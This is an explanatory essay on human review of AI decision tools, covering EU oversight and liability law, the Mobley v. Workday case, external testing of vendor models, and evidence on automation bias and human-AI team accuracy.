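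Two features of Article 10 would help the claims reviewer if they applied to her. One is the protection from reprisal, which has no counterpart in Article 26 of the AI Act. EU whistle-blower law protects staff who report a breach of the AI Act, but overriding a recommendation does not count as reporting a breach. The other is a duty to provide "sufficient human resources" for oversight. The AI Act has no equally direct rule on staffing and leaves employers free to organise their own resources.

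Platforms must also inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to introduce new automated systems or substantially change existing ones. The representatives may choose an expert to help them, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert, within reason. This help matters when a system is opaque, because without it a works council (the elected body that represents staff in many European companies) would know little more about the system than the employer chose to tell it.

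The protection has reached few workplaces so far. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and until a country does so, an employee generally cannot enforce it against a private company. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published work plans, and a few had rules that covered part of the directive. In late November, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), eight governments, including Germany's, had not published a draft. The Commission can take late governments to court, and in 2025 the EU's highest court fined Germany €34 million over its delay with the whistle-blower directive.

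Unions want similar rights in ordinary workplaces. Info.sk's *AI sa zneužíva na kontrolu zamestnancov, varujú európske odbory* reports that Giulio Romani of the European Trade Union Confederation told members of the European Parliament that AI at work was already out of control. The confederation demands "human command", which would include a right for workers to contest and overturn automated decisions, and compulsory union involvement. It wants these rules in the proposed Quality Jobs Act, on which the Commission consulted unions and employers until 28 September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Labour exploitation and AI oversight targeted in EU’s push*.

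Social Europe's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* argues that even consultation is too weak, because employers can tell staff about a system shortly before installing it. It calls for collective bargaining over whether to introduce a system and how to design it. Most of the article concerns workers whom algorithms schedule and rate, but it also complains that employers may expect staff to produce more because AI supposedly makes them faster, even though they spend much of their time checking and correcting its output. That complaint applies directly to the claims reviewer, for whom bargaining could settle how many files a day are reasonable and whether a manager may use her override rate against her.

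The AI Act expressly permits national laws and collective agreements that are more favourable to workers. In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. This includes software that records every override, so a works council could bargain over the records even where the AI Act did not apply.

Employers resist parts of this programme. Human Rights Watch reports that employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of the Platform Work Directive. In Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*, lawyers at Littler, a firm that advises employers, warn that the stricter requirements for automated systems may be challenging in some countries. An employer could also object that protection from discipline would shield reviewers who override the system carelessly, or who reject every recommendation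 because they dislike the system. This worry is fair, but the rule can protect the decision to override without protecting careless work. An insurer could still discipline a reviewer who ignored a document in the file and overrode the system, as long as it would equally discipline one who ignored the same document and followed the system.

### Cost, vagueness and paper compliance

Giving staff the time that sound judgement takes is expensive. If the insurer gave its reviewers twice as long for every file, it would need twice as many reviewers, premiums would rise, and honest claimants might wait longer for their money. The EU accepted a version of this objection when it relaxed Article 4. The preamble to the amending regulation cites data showing that strict literacy obligations created an additional compliance burden, particularly for smaller companies.

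A training course may be a burden for a ten-person firm, but that is a weak argument against asking more of an insurer that refuses thousands of claims a year. A large insurer could also give more time to refusals and large claims, where mistakes do the most harm, and leave quick payments as they are, rather than double the time for every file. Social Europe cites an OECD experiment in three German firms in which consulting workers improved the quality of their jobs without sacrificing the productivity gains. Three firms can't show that this holds generally, but they are evidence against the assumption that every concession to staff reduces output. Sometimes, however, checking will cost more than the system saves. People who hold this view would then say that the insurer should not use the system for those decisions, or should find another safeguard and stop telling claimants that a person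 has reviewed their case.

The vagueness objection is harder to answer. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it remains difficult to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system's limitations well enough. Compliance will also be difficult to test. A manager who wants to obey Article 26 cannot look up how many files a day are too many. Guidance may help. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has a guide on Article 14, and the Commission has to issue guidelines on both Articles. But no general guideline is likely to set a number of minutes per case that suits loan applications, mammograms and benefit claims alike.

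Negligence law has long relied on the equally vague word "reasonable", which courts have defined case by case. With this approach, the first employers found liable would have had no earlier rulings to guide them. But many breaches would be clear under any definition. A reviewer lacks authority if she needs a manager's signature to override the system, and she lacks information if she has never been told how often it is wrong. Company or industry agreements could settle the harder questions, because the people who negotiate them know how long a particular kind of file takes.

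An employer can still comply with a precise rule only on paper. The insurer could buy an hour of online training, name the reviewer as its human overseer and file the certificates, yet still give her seven minutes for each claim. Checklists have the same weakness. One of the frameworks Htin recommends has thirty-six questions about how people and AI work together, and a company could answer all of them thoughtfully without hiring anyone.

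A certificate may even leave the reviewer worse off. After a wrongful refusal, the insurer can point out that it taught her about automation bias and that she signed to confirm it. Training that the insurer owed her before anyone could blame her then becomes evidence against her. To prevent this, a court or regulator would have to look beyond the training records to the conditions she worked under that day, including how many files were in her queue, what information was on her screen and how colleagues who overrode the system had been treated. The insurer would hold nearly all of this evidence. Under Article 26 it could delete the system's logs after six months unless another rule required it to keep them longer, and a claimant may well take more than six months to dispute a refusal.

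## The view that the supplier should carry more of the duty

Even if an insurer kept every log, it could not learn from them why its software recommends refusing some claims. The supplier chose the training data, tested the model before selling it and can still change it, so people who hold this view want suppliers to answer for more of the harm. They may still hold the insurer responsible, but they object that a supplier that could fix a fault can instead leave thousands of reviewers to watch for it.

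### The cheapest cost avoider

The economic case for this view comes from Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar and judge. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he asked how the law could keep down the total cost of accidents, including what people spend to prevent them. One of his answers was to make the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, the "cheapest cost avoider", pay for it. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Calabresi's test compares the costs of different parties, unlike the Learned Hand formula, which compares the cost of one party's precaution with the expected harm.

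Suppose forty insurers, each with fifty reviewers, use a claims system that misreads the exclusion for slow leaks. The supplier could correct the fault for £400,000. If all 2,000 reviewers instead spent ten extra minutes a day looking for the mistake, at £30 an hour, it would cost their employers £10,000 a day, or £2.2 million over 220 working days, and the reviewers would still miss some errors.

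Htin applies the principle to AI, arguing that a developer can build in interpretability during training for much less than its customers would together spend on oversight. Htin gives no cost figures, and the comparison may fail for large neural networks, which nobody can yet make fully intelligible, however much they spend. The argument is stronger for tasks suppliers already know how to do, such as counting errors and correcting known faults. Htin would treat a supplier's failure to fix a known fault after sale as negligence, because sending a software update is far cheaper than recalling cars.

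Htin would also reverse the burden of proof. If a system caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume the developer was negligent unless the developer could show it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. This would help victims, since the developer has the records. But a supplier could keep perfect records about a bad model. Htin prefers this approach to strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful, because strict liability might discourage innovation and open-source development.

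### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU has chosen strict liability for some of these harms. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers compensate people injured by a defective product. It replaces a 1985 directive under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The new directive expressly includes software and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer, but it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

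A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use it and whether it can keep learning after sale. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after that point. This defence fails if the defect came from an update under the manufacturer's control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

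Under Article 9, claimants who present enough evidence to make their claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court must presume under Article 10 that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. Once a claimant establishes a defect, the court must also presume that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.

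Another presumption in Article 10 covers complex products. Htin presents it as applying whenever the system is too complex for the victim to show how it did the damage. The article itself is stricter, because the claimant must also show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. If a hospital's AI tool missed a patient's tumour, the patient could not rely on complexity alone, since even a good tool misses some tumours. Evidence that the tool missed far more tumours than its supplier had stated would help, though the supplier could still try to rebut the presumption. The supplier could not reduce what it owed the patient by arguing that the hospital had also supervised the tool badly.

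None of this helps a homeowner whose insurer wrongly refuses a claim. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. According to its preamble, purely financial loss and discrimination do not by themselves make a manufacturer liable. Most decisions about insurance, credit and benefits therefore fall outside it. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to sue over other kinds of harm, but withdrew it in 2025.

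The new rules apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products remain under the old rules in every country. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for writing the new rules into national law, but some countries may not be ready, given the slow start of the Platform Work Directive.

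### Mobley v. Workday

In the United States, job applicants are trying to hold a supplier, Workday, liable for discrimination, one of the harms that the EU directive leaves out. Workday sells software that employers use to sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and every employer rejected him. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour.

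Judge Rita Lin let Mobley's case against Workday proceed in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024). Federal discrimination laws count "any agent" of an employer as an employer, and Mobley alleges that employers delegated the work of rejecting or advancing applicants to Workday's tools. Lin wrote that a company selling spreadsheets would not be an agent, even if an employer used its spreadsheet to filter out everyone over forty, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

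Lin also considered a hypothetical supplier that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers who buy it. The employers would not have intended to discriminate, so unless the supplier could be liable, apparently nobody would be. This is a strong argument for supplier liability when employers cannot audit what they buy. The hypothetical is not evidence that Workday did this, and Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not alleged facts to support them.

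The most recent major ruling, on 22 June 2026, extended the case to California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the court rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable under that law only if its customers were. If the allegations are true, Workday is directly liable for its own part in the screening. Lin also allowed a claim that the software can screen out people with disabilities through proxies such as gaps in their employment history, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for adding it.

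Workday denies the allegations. It says that its tools consider only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions, and that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process", as quoted in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify classes that could include millions of applicants. Their experts found gaps in rejection rates of more than 18 standard deviations for Black applicants and more than 15 for women, according to lawyers at Duane Morris in the firm's *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Chance is a very poor explanation for these gaps, but the figures do not measure how large the gaps are. With a million applicants in each of two groups, rejection rates of 90% and 91% would differ by about 24 standard deviations. The plaintiffs also point to rejections sent overnight and at weekends, which suggest that nobody read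 the applications.

Workday replied on 10 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that each customer switches on and configures the tools, so a court would have to examine the employers' decisions job by job. Workday also wants to break up a separate group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age discrimination claim, saying there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of them. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that these people could still sue individually if the group is broken up.

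Lin is due to hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools disadvantaged anyone unlawfully, or whether employers delegated decisions to them. The age claim also raises the disputed question of whether the federal statute protects job applicants from practices that are neutral on their face but disadvantage older people more. According to HR Dive, two federal appeals courts have held that it does not. Lin disagrees with them, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

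### What the supplier cannot see

An order about evidence in the same case supports both the argument for supplier liability and the main reply to it. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that on 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge let Workday withhold the data from its bias tests. Attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the test results to give legal advice. The order therefore allowed Workday, which knew most about the tools' possible biases, to keep that knowledge private.

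But the judge also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. In *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, Montgomery (2026) objects to this kind of arrangement, in which everyone can blame someone else. Air Canada blamed its chatbot and Workday blames the people who use its software, and Montgomery thinks both arguments are ways to avoid responsibility.

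Workday's argument still has some force, because a sound product can be badly deployed. For example, a supplier might design a fraud score so that claims above 85 are referred to an investigator. An insurer that wants to cut its payouts might instead tell reviewers to refuse any claim above 60, then raise their caseload. The supplier may not know about either change, and Htin accepts that developers cannot monitor countless deployments. Here the insurer is the cheapest cost avoider, because it can prevent the harm by withdrawing its instruction.

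The principle therefore makes suppliers responsible for faults that recur across customers, and deploying organisations responsible for faults that come from their own data, settings and targets. They share responsibility for some harms, because a supplier that knows customers often misuse a threshold could warn them or restrict the setting.

### Testing a system from the outside

An organisation can learn a good deal about a system it deploys but cannot inspect. One American hospital did so with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, developed the model, and hundreds of hospitals used it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays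 at Michigan Medicine.

The researchers measured how often Epic's model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. A coin toss would score 0.5. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of all hospital stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

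Epic disputed the study, saying the researchers had not allowed for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. Part of the gap may also reflect different definitions of sepsis. In October 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now recommended training it on a hospital's own data before use. Kamran and colleagues later tested the original model again at Michigan, in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). The model did about as well as chance when they counted only predictions made before doctors started treatment, so some of its apparent success came from patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis.

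The insurer could run a similar test on its own closed claims. Experienced staff would decide a sample again without seeing the software's recommendations, because the original decisions may have been wrong. The sample should exclude claims that the supplier used for training, which would make the software look better than it is. For an error rate p in a random sample of n claims, the 95% margin of error is roughly

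1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If the software is wrong about 3% of claims, a sample of 1,100 claims gives a margin of error of about one percentage point, and a sample of 100 gives a margin of more than three.

An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate in one subgroup, so the insurer should also ask the supplier for error rates by subgroup and check them. If the overall rate across 10,000 claims is 3%, for example, it could be 18% for 500 claims on very old houses and about 2% for the rest. A reviewer who knew this could spend more time on the old houses. Estimating a small group's error rate precisely takes many more cases from that group, which is one reason for insurers to pool their results.

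Past claims may differ from new ones, so the next step is a silent run, in which the software scores incoming claims while staff decide them without seeing the scores. The insurer can then compare the scores and the staff decisions with experienced reviewers' conclusions and the results of later complaints. A silent run protects claimants from a bad system during the test, but it can't show how staff will behave once they can see the scores.

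The results hold only for the version tested, so the contract should require notice before the supplier changes the model, and enough time to repeat the test while the old version stays in use. Htin suggests an approach from medical devices, where the US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers set out planned changes in advance, along with how they will check those changes and what risks the changes may bring.

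The contract should also guarantee access to logs. These should record which version scored each claim, what data it used and whether the reviewer saw the result. The insurer should keep them for longer than the six months the AI Act requires. In Mobley, such records could show whether the software scored a particular applicant.

A supplier's assurance that it tests for bias does not replace the test results. Workday had published a fact sheet that mentioned its bias testing, and the magistrate judge held that this did not oblige the company to disclose the data. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct such tests so that the results stay privileged. An insurer that followed this advice for its own tests would have a reason to hide the error rates from its reviewers, because sharing them for everyday use could undermine the claim that the tests were for legal advice.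 The insurer should therefore run at least one set of tests whose results its staff can see.

A large insurer can refuse to buy from a supplier that rejects these terms. A small broker has less bargaining power and may have too few claims for a useful test. It could rely on a test that a trade association runs for its members, if the other members' claims are similar to its own. If the broker cannot get credible error rates, it should not use the system to recommend refusals. It could still use the system for work that staff can check against the file, such as finding the policy clause that applies to a burst pipe.

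## The view that human review cannot be the safeguard

Even a claims system that passes every test will get some claims wrong, and the insurer relies on its reviewer to catch these errors. People who hold the fourth view think she will miss too many for her review to count as protection, whoever takes the blame afterwards. They argue that a system should be safe enough to use even without a person checking it.

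### Two flaws in requiring human oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green thinks all three approaches fail. An agency can get round the first by having somebody approve every output. The second works only if officials override the right recommendations, and most of the evidence suggests that they don't. American judges who used risk scores, for example, often detained defendants whom the algorithm had recommended releasing, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Detaining more people than the algorithm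 recommended doesn't prove that the judges made more mistakes, but the difference by race is hard to defend.

The third approach adds conditions, such as authority to override the system and an understanding of how it works. Green argues that these conditions either do little to improve decisions or are extremely hard to achieve. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its bad predictions, which is harder than making a prediction themselves. He also cites a more encouraging study, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

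The second flaw is that requiring human oversight can make a weak system look acceptable. In State v. Loomis (2016), Wisconsin's highest court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because there is no reason to use a score that may not change any sentence. If the score may change sentences, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so, instead of relying on judges to correct it.

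Oversight also gives an organisation somebody to blame. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the companies behind the technology and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief has admitted the system is wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

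### Proving that oversight works before relying on it

Green does not want agencies simply to remove the human overseer. He proposes that an agency first justify in writing both the algorithm and any human oversight of it, and then obtain approval from the public or an elected body. Some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, he would ban outright. For the rest, the right arrangement depends on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

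| | Decision needs little individual judgement | Decision needs a lot of individual judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or wholly automated | Mainly or wholly human, with the algorithm only where research shows that it helps |
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or wholly human, with the algorithm only where research shows that it helps | Wholly human |

Green considers an algorithm trustworthy if it has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness on the task in question, and if its code, training data and development are open to scrutiny. The home insurer's secret fraud score would fail the second condition even if it passed the tests.

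If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also show that the combination improves decisions. Developers would first run quick, cheap experiments with members of the public, then run experiments with the staff who will do the job. Until there are results, everyone should assume that the oversight does not work. For the insurer, this would mean giving reviewers a sample of claims with known answers, some with the system's recommendation and some without, and comparing their decisions.

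One test before launch may not be enough. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports experiments in which people who received direct answers from an AI came to rely on it more over time. When the AI later gave wrong guidance, they were less able to detect even obvious errors. A reviewer who does well in her first week may therefore do worse after six months, so the insurer would have to repeat the test.

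Green's second stage is harder to apply to a private company. He models it on a rule in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. No elected council approves an insurer's software. An insurance regulator would be the closest equivalent, but it would have to act for claimants who have no vote on its decision.

### How often people follow wrong advice

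Critics often cite an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a score on a standard scale of how suspicious it looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested score, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the scores themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to win the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

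According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, inexperienced radiologists scored 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestions were correct and 19.8% when they were wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Because the comparison is with correct advice, not with no advice, part of the gap may reflect help from good advice rather than harm from bad advice.

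*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids this problem by comparing the same nine readers of brain scans with and without AI. Inexperienced readers rated scans as normal in 63.3% of readings when they worked alone, but in only 23.3% when the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers gave a normal rating in 63.3% of readings in both conditions. With so few readers, this is weak evidence that experts are immune, but it suggests that wrong advice can badly mislead inexperienced readers.

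*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, produced a much lower figure. It found automation bias in about 7% of cases, close to the 6% to 11% reported in earlier medical studies. In the study, 28 trained experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. Overall, they did better with the AI.

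The two studies measure different things. Rosbach and colleagues counted only cases in which an expert answered correctly alone and then incorrectly after wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues measured how often radiologists were right when the advice was wrong, so their figures include mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* uses a third measure, which counts every answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion.

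The choice of measure can change the result greatly. Suppose an AI is wrong about 10 of 100 scans. A doctor working alone would get eight of those ten right, but after seeing the AI's advice she gets four right. Her accuracy on those ten scans falls from 80% to 40%, but across all 100 scans she loses four right answers, a rate of 4%. If the AI had been wrong about 30 scans, the same proportion as in the main part of the mammogram experiment, the same drop in accuracy would have produced a rate of 12%.

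The tasks also differed, since a radiologist who accepts a wrong score has made a clear error, whereas a pathologist can move part of the way towards a wrong percentage. In the pathology study, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate, so the 7% does not capture all of its effect. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. However, some of the experts might have changed their answers between the two sessions even without an AI.

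The insurer cannot infer from either figure how often its reviewer will follow a wrong recommendation. The advice in the mammogram experiment was wrong far more often than that of most systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. But not all of these differences make the workplace safer, because staff have less reason to expect an error when errors are rare.

People can also be misled when the AI fails to flag a problem. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so the fall may be a different size in ordinary screening.

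### Whether a person and an AI do better than the AI alone

Catching some of the system's mistakes is not enough to make a reviewer useful, because she may also reject correct recommendations. If every mistake counts equally, her review reduces the total only if

e × c > (1 − e) × o

where e is the system's error rate, c is the share of its errors that she corrects, and o is the share of its correct recommendations that she wrongly overrides. Suppose the system is wrong about 30 of 1,000 claims and she corrects half of those. If she also overrides 2% of the other 970, she adds about 19 new mistakes. The total rises from 30 to about 34. With an error rate of 20%, the same reviewer would be a great help, correcting 100 mistakes and adding only 16. So the better the system becomes, the more accurate its reviewer has to be.

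Experiments have produced the same pattern. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), the meta-analysis found that adding AI improved results when people had been better than the AI, but that the combination did significantly worse than the AI alone when the AI had been better. These experiments predate the reasoning models that companies began to release in late 2024, so they are weak evidence of how large the gap is now. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies similarly found that doctors working with AI did no better than the AI alone.

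People may fail to improve on an AI because they trust it too little as well as too much. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about a study of 227 radiologists. On one measure, the AI was more accurate than 78% of them, but seeing its advice did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave it too little weight. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions in the mammogram experiment seem to have given the AI's advice too much weight. Reviewers need to tell good advice from bad, and both groups had trouble doing so.

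Results also depend on how the work is organised. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reported a better result on the same cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its own analysis with the doctor's, point out where the two differed and criticise both.

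Seventy doctors took part. Those who first answered with conventional resources scored 75%, rising to 82% after they saw the AI's analysis. Those who saw the AI's analysis before giving their own scored 85%. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group's score with the AI's help. The trial is therefore good evidence that this AI helped doctors, but no evidence that the doctors improved on the AI. It was too small to rule out a modest difference between the AI alone and doctors using it, in either direction. Everett and colleagues credit the new way of working, rather than a better model, for the improvement over the earlier trial. This is plausible, but neither trial randomly assigned doctors to the ordinary or the customised version, so the comparison is indirect.

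The doctors' opinions could also influence the AI's output. When the doctors went first, the AI's list of diagnoses contained all three of theirs in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An organisation that feeds its reviewer's opinion into the software should not treat the software's agreement as independent confirmation.

Later studies give some support to combining doctors with AI. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarises meta-analyses from 2026 in which doctors with a language model did better on average than doctors without one, though many of the underlying studies had a substantial risk of bias. The best evidence from real care is a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, which Sánchez also reviews. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readers, and their reading workload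 fell by 44%. But the trial and the meta-analyses compare assisted doctors with unassisted ones, so they do not settle, for Green's critics or his supporters, whether the AI would have done better without a doctor.

### Refuse the system or automate openly

Some critics of human review say that an organisation should not use a system if it would be unwilling to let the system decide alone. Instead, they say, it should improve the system or leave the decision to people. Green applies this reasoning to COMPAS, arguing that if the Wisconsin court would not have allowed the score without human oversight, it had little evidence for allowing it with oversight.

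Ezekiel Emanuel, a doctor and bioethicist, and three co-authors argued for removing the human reviewer from parts of medicine in a JAMA essay in August 2026. Medical Economics reports that they expect AI to be ready to work alone in some clinical tasks by 2030, and think doctors who supervise a system that outperforms them are likely to make its results worse. In one of the studies they cite, OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 difficult cases, while 20 doctors who reviewed 302 of those cases did so in 15.9%. In a randomised trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

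Most of their evidence comes from simulations, as they acknowledge. *Beyond autonomy*, which argues for keeping doctors involved, notes that Google's diagnostic system AMIE did well in text conversations with unlimited time and no real patients. Two of the essay's authors also have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. These interests are a reason to examine their choice of studies closely, but they do not make the results wrong.

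Regulation and liability assume a supervising human, as epocrates notes in its summary of the essay, and removing the doctor leaves that role empty. The organisation that chose the system could take on the role itself. An insurer that automated openly would tell claimants that no person had reviewed their claims, issue the decisions in its own name and pay for the mistakes. It could not blame a reviewer, and it would have a stronger reason to find out how often the software was wrong.

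The two conclusions partly agree, because Green's scheme also allows automation when a trustworthy algorithm makes a decision that needs little judgement. They differ on decisions such as diagnosis, which need judgement but on which an AI may still score higher than people. Emanuel and colleagues see better results as a reason to let the AI work alone. Green would keep the decision with people, because balancing conflicting goals in an individual case takes more than prediction.

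For the insurer, it also matters who a mistake harms. The insurer has accepted the risk of losing money when the software wrongly pays a small claim, but a wrongful refusal harms a claimant who never agreed to that risk. The insurer could therefore automate small payments openly and have people decide possible refusals without seeing the software's recommendation. This would cost more than the present review, and the reviewers would make mistakes of their own. Rajpurkar proposes a similar division for radiology, in which the AI reads the cases it is confident about and doctors read the rest. That division depends on a well-tested measure of confidence, and a language model's stated confidence is not such a measure.

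### What else a human reviewer is for

Nearly all of this evidence concerns accuracy, but a reviewer may serve other purposes. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish nine roles a person may have in an automated system. These include correcting errors, stopping a failing system, giving reasons for a decision, protecting the dignity of the people it affects and taking legal responsibility. They criticise lawmakers for requiring human involvement without deciding what the person should do.

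Human reviewers need different support depending on their role. Someone who corrects errors needs time, relevant knowledge and evidence that the system lacks. Someone who can stop the system needs error rates across many cases and the authority to switch it off. Someone who gives reasons needs more than an unexplained score.

Another purpose of involving a person, according to *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017), is to make somebody bear the consequences of a mistake, which gives them an incentive to prevent it. This works only if they have the power to do so.

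Dignity is a stronger reason to keep people involved. Participants in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) saw clear advantages in AI but wanted to keep some humanity in decisions, and their opinions often depended on what the people and the AI would each do. Somebody who has lost a kitchen to a burst pipe may reasonably want to explain the loss to a person who can respond. A reviewer who approves a refusal with one click and never speaks to the claimant hardly gives them that chance. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that researchers on human oversight, who usually study whether the professional exercises good judgement, should also study whether the person subject to the decision can understand, question and help to change it.

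An appeal can meet some of this need, because the claimant can add facts that the software never had. It also gives the reviewer a reason to look closely at one case, rather than search sixty files a day for a rare mistake. Green warns that a right to human review puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, and that many will lack the knowledge or means to use it. An insurer therefore cannot infer from a low number of appeals that it makes few mistakes.

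Unusual cases are another reason to involve people. Wood and Rebera argue that people can understand and respond to situations in ways that nobody can reduce to rules. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge a few recent studies in which doctors matched or outperformed AI, including on cases with atypical features. Such cases may be too rare to change an average score, so a trial could find that doctors add nothing overall even if they help a few patients a great deal. To keep that benefit, the organisation has to get unusual cases to someone with time to consider them. Software that sorts the files may miss the unusual ones, so staff and claimants also need a way to send a case to a person.

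## Whether training stops people following wrong advice

Organisations that keep people in charge of decisions usually send them on a course, partly because EU law calls for some measures to support AI literacy. A typical course explains how AI systems work, why they make mistakes and how to question their output. The claims reviewer could pass such a course and still refuse a valid claim because the software recommended refusal. Experiments show fairly clearly that trained people still follow wrong advice. It is much harder to say whether they follow it less than they would have without the training.

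### Doctors who had taken a 20-hour course

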